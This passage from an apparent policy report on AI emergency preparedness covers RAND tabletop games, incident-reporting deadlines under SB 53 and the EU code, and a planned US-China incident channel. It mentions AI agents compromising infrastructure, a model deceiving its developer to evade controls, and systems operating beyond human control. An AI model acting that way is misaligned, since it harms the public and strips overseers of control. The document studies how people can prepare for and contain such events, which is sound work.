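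Players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures, worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the government knew which those were or could shut down only those. In one game they realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet links needed to coordinate any response. In two games they argued over whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines, since people might also smash equipment the country needed.

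These games show how one missing fact, the attacker's identity, can delay a whole set of decisions, and that experienced people could not name an existing plan for this situation. They cannot show that a real attack would be hard to attribute, because the designers wrote that uncertainty into the story. Two-hour tabletop games also don't reproduce exhaustion. RAND has suggested that players in future runs may be able to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those games with the first four would give some idea of how much the missing fact matters.

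RAND has since run many more games. Girven, who works on them, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a later total in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a game about biological threats in which the proposals included better early warning and monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. Although the threat was very different, officials again asked for information they did not have.

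Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government's backing adds a conflict of interest that the American scenario lacked, since a cabinet may be slow to believe that a model it has supported is causing the damage.

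The think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office held a full day of scenario work in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. They concluded that governments should prepare at once for the most difficult scenarios, but called their findings preliminary.

In the game Intelligence Rising, players run governments and technology companies that are racing to build advanced AI. Facilitators who have run dozens of games report that races tend to be destabilising and that an unexpected crisis can change the course of a game. These reports are the impressions of people who know the game well, and players do not face the real consequences of losing a race. The reports are still useful because rivals in the game can misread one another, whereas in most RAND scenarios the players are all on the same side.

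Written plans have similar gaps. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) looked to counter-terrorism and pandemic planning for ways to prepare for AI threats whose form and timing are uncertain. A year later, Somani and colleagues still found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little work covers what to do once a system is operating outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing it and making society more resilient.

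In April 2025 China's president, Xi Jinping, also called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that the preventive stages of China's general emergency framework closely match the safety policies of leading AI companies, which test for dangerous abilities and set out in advance what to do if they find them. This gives the two countries a shared starting point, but similar written plans do not show how either country would perform under pressure.

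### Reporting deadlines and the speed of events

Legal deadlines can reduce one source of friction by making companies tell the authorities what they know. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the AI Act, sets shorter deadlines for some incidents.

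| Rule | Kind of incident | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

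SB 53 counts its reporting deadline from when the company discovers the incident, and the EU code counts from when the company learns that its model was involved. Neither deadline helps while the company is unaware. In the Hugging Face case, a five-day deadline would not have started until a week after the attack ended, and OpenAI announced its role the next day, so the deadline would have made no difference.

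A five-day limit would have mattered more in the Medicare case. If counted from the security team's record of 12 August, the limit would have expired 24 days before OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency. But under both rules, reports go to the authorities in California or Europe, who would then have had to warn Australia.

The definitions are also a problem. Most of the incidents that SB 53 lists involve injury, death or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only in some circumstances, so a serious break-in that hurts nobody might not count. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) observes that SB 53 and the EU code both refer to loss of control, although policymakers have no shared, practical understanding of the term. Two honest companies could therefore reach different conclusions about similar events.

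Much shorter deadlines would produce more false alarms and errors. The EU code partly avoids this by letting a company send a brief first report and add to it later. A report due in two days still comes too late to help stop a failure that spreads in minutes, but it can help governments prepare for the next one or deal with a crisis that lasts for weeks.

### The US-China incident channel

In a contest, a government may need to assure a rival that an attack was an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the AI researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026. He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it had not ordered the attack.

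The United States and China have discussed an emergency channel since 2023. After the failed talks in Switzerland, they agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in a channel revived in the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. In September they held their first formal AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gave the AI talks a regular venue, but a dispute over tariffs or computer chips could now delay them.

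On 25 September the White House announced an agreement to set up a channel for "SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term. China's statement the next day referred to "AI incidents". The passages from both statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not define an incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

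There is still little sign of a working US-China alert channel. In remarks on 11 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave no start date and did not explain how the two sides would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November and expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

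After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Officials who were not in the room would have to rely on one participant's account.

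A telephone hotline between the US and China is easier to set up than the arrangements it depends on. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government first needs a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably need technical staff to do it. Without the domestic systems, the official who answers the hotline in Washington may know less about an American model than the laboratory that built it, and nothing about an incident the laboratory has not reported.

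Even with a working channel, a government that had ordered an attack would have a strong incentive to call it an accident. Each side's claims would be more convincing if it could share evidence, such as parts of an agent's log, without revealing how its models work. That is difficult, and the two governments have not announced a way to do it.

### Preparing without knowing the crisis

Friction makes a detailed script for a future AI crisis a poor use of effort. It makes four simpler preparations more valuable, though all of them have drawbacks.

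Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers hold regular exercises to practise raising an alarm to the right level. A two-hour game with 14 people takes only 28 person-hours, plus the organisers' work. It can reveal that nobody has a rival laboratory's emergency number, but it can't show whether a shutdown command works. To test that, a company has to stop real machines, which interrupts research and may cause damage.

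A response team needs slack, which includes enough people for shifts, a way to communicate if ordinary networks fail, and backups for essential services. A laboratory also needs enough room in its schedule to pause a model for a week. Most of this looks like waste in a normal year. When companies compete, slack may also let a less careful rival get ahead, so each has a reason to keep less of it than would be best for everyone. Backups that all run on the same cloud service could also fail together, just as rain can delay several columns of an army at once.

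The five-second halt in 2010 was a simple trigger that worked without anyone having to understand the crash. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts similarly makes pausing the default. Such a rule causes false alarms, and an opponent who knows it can set off a pause on purpose. Simple triggers are therefore best for steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing a test. A person should make decisions that are harder to reverse, such as disconnecting a hospital.

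Someone must have the authority to stop a model, and someone else must be able to do it when that person is asleep or out of reach. Settling this in advance would save time during a crisis. But people can misuse emergency powers or use them too soon, and players in two of RAND's games discussed the risks that built-in shutdown switches would pose to security and civil rights. One safeguard would be for an emergency order to lapse after a day unless a more senior official confirmed it. Confirmation would be another step that could fail, so this safeguard suits temporary measures best.

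A less obvious danger of rehearsal is that people may practise for the wrong crisis. On 28 October 1962, three days after the incident with the bear, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to strike near Tampa, Florida. Sagan found that a test tape simulating such an attack, meant to help the operators prepare, had been running when a satellite came over the horizon, and they had confused the two.

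Training can also mislead people more slowly. Officials who have practised only for foreign cyberattacks may look for a foreign culprit when their own country's software is to blame. In RAND's scenario, they could mobilise against China just when they needed its help, while a team that had never rehearsed might hesitate.

This is a good reason to vary the exercises, but not to give them up. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argues that uncertainty about AI threats calls for well-informed policymakers and a fast response, which does not require predicting the threat correctly. Organisers could hide the kind of crisis until halfway through and sometimes make the obvious explanation wrong. Players would then have to notice that their first diagnosis was wrong, tell the people already acting on it, and undo what they had started. A team that practises this will sometimes abandon a diagnosis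 that was right, so organisers also need to run exercises where the obvious explanation is right.
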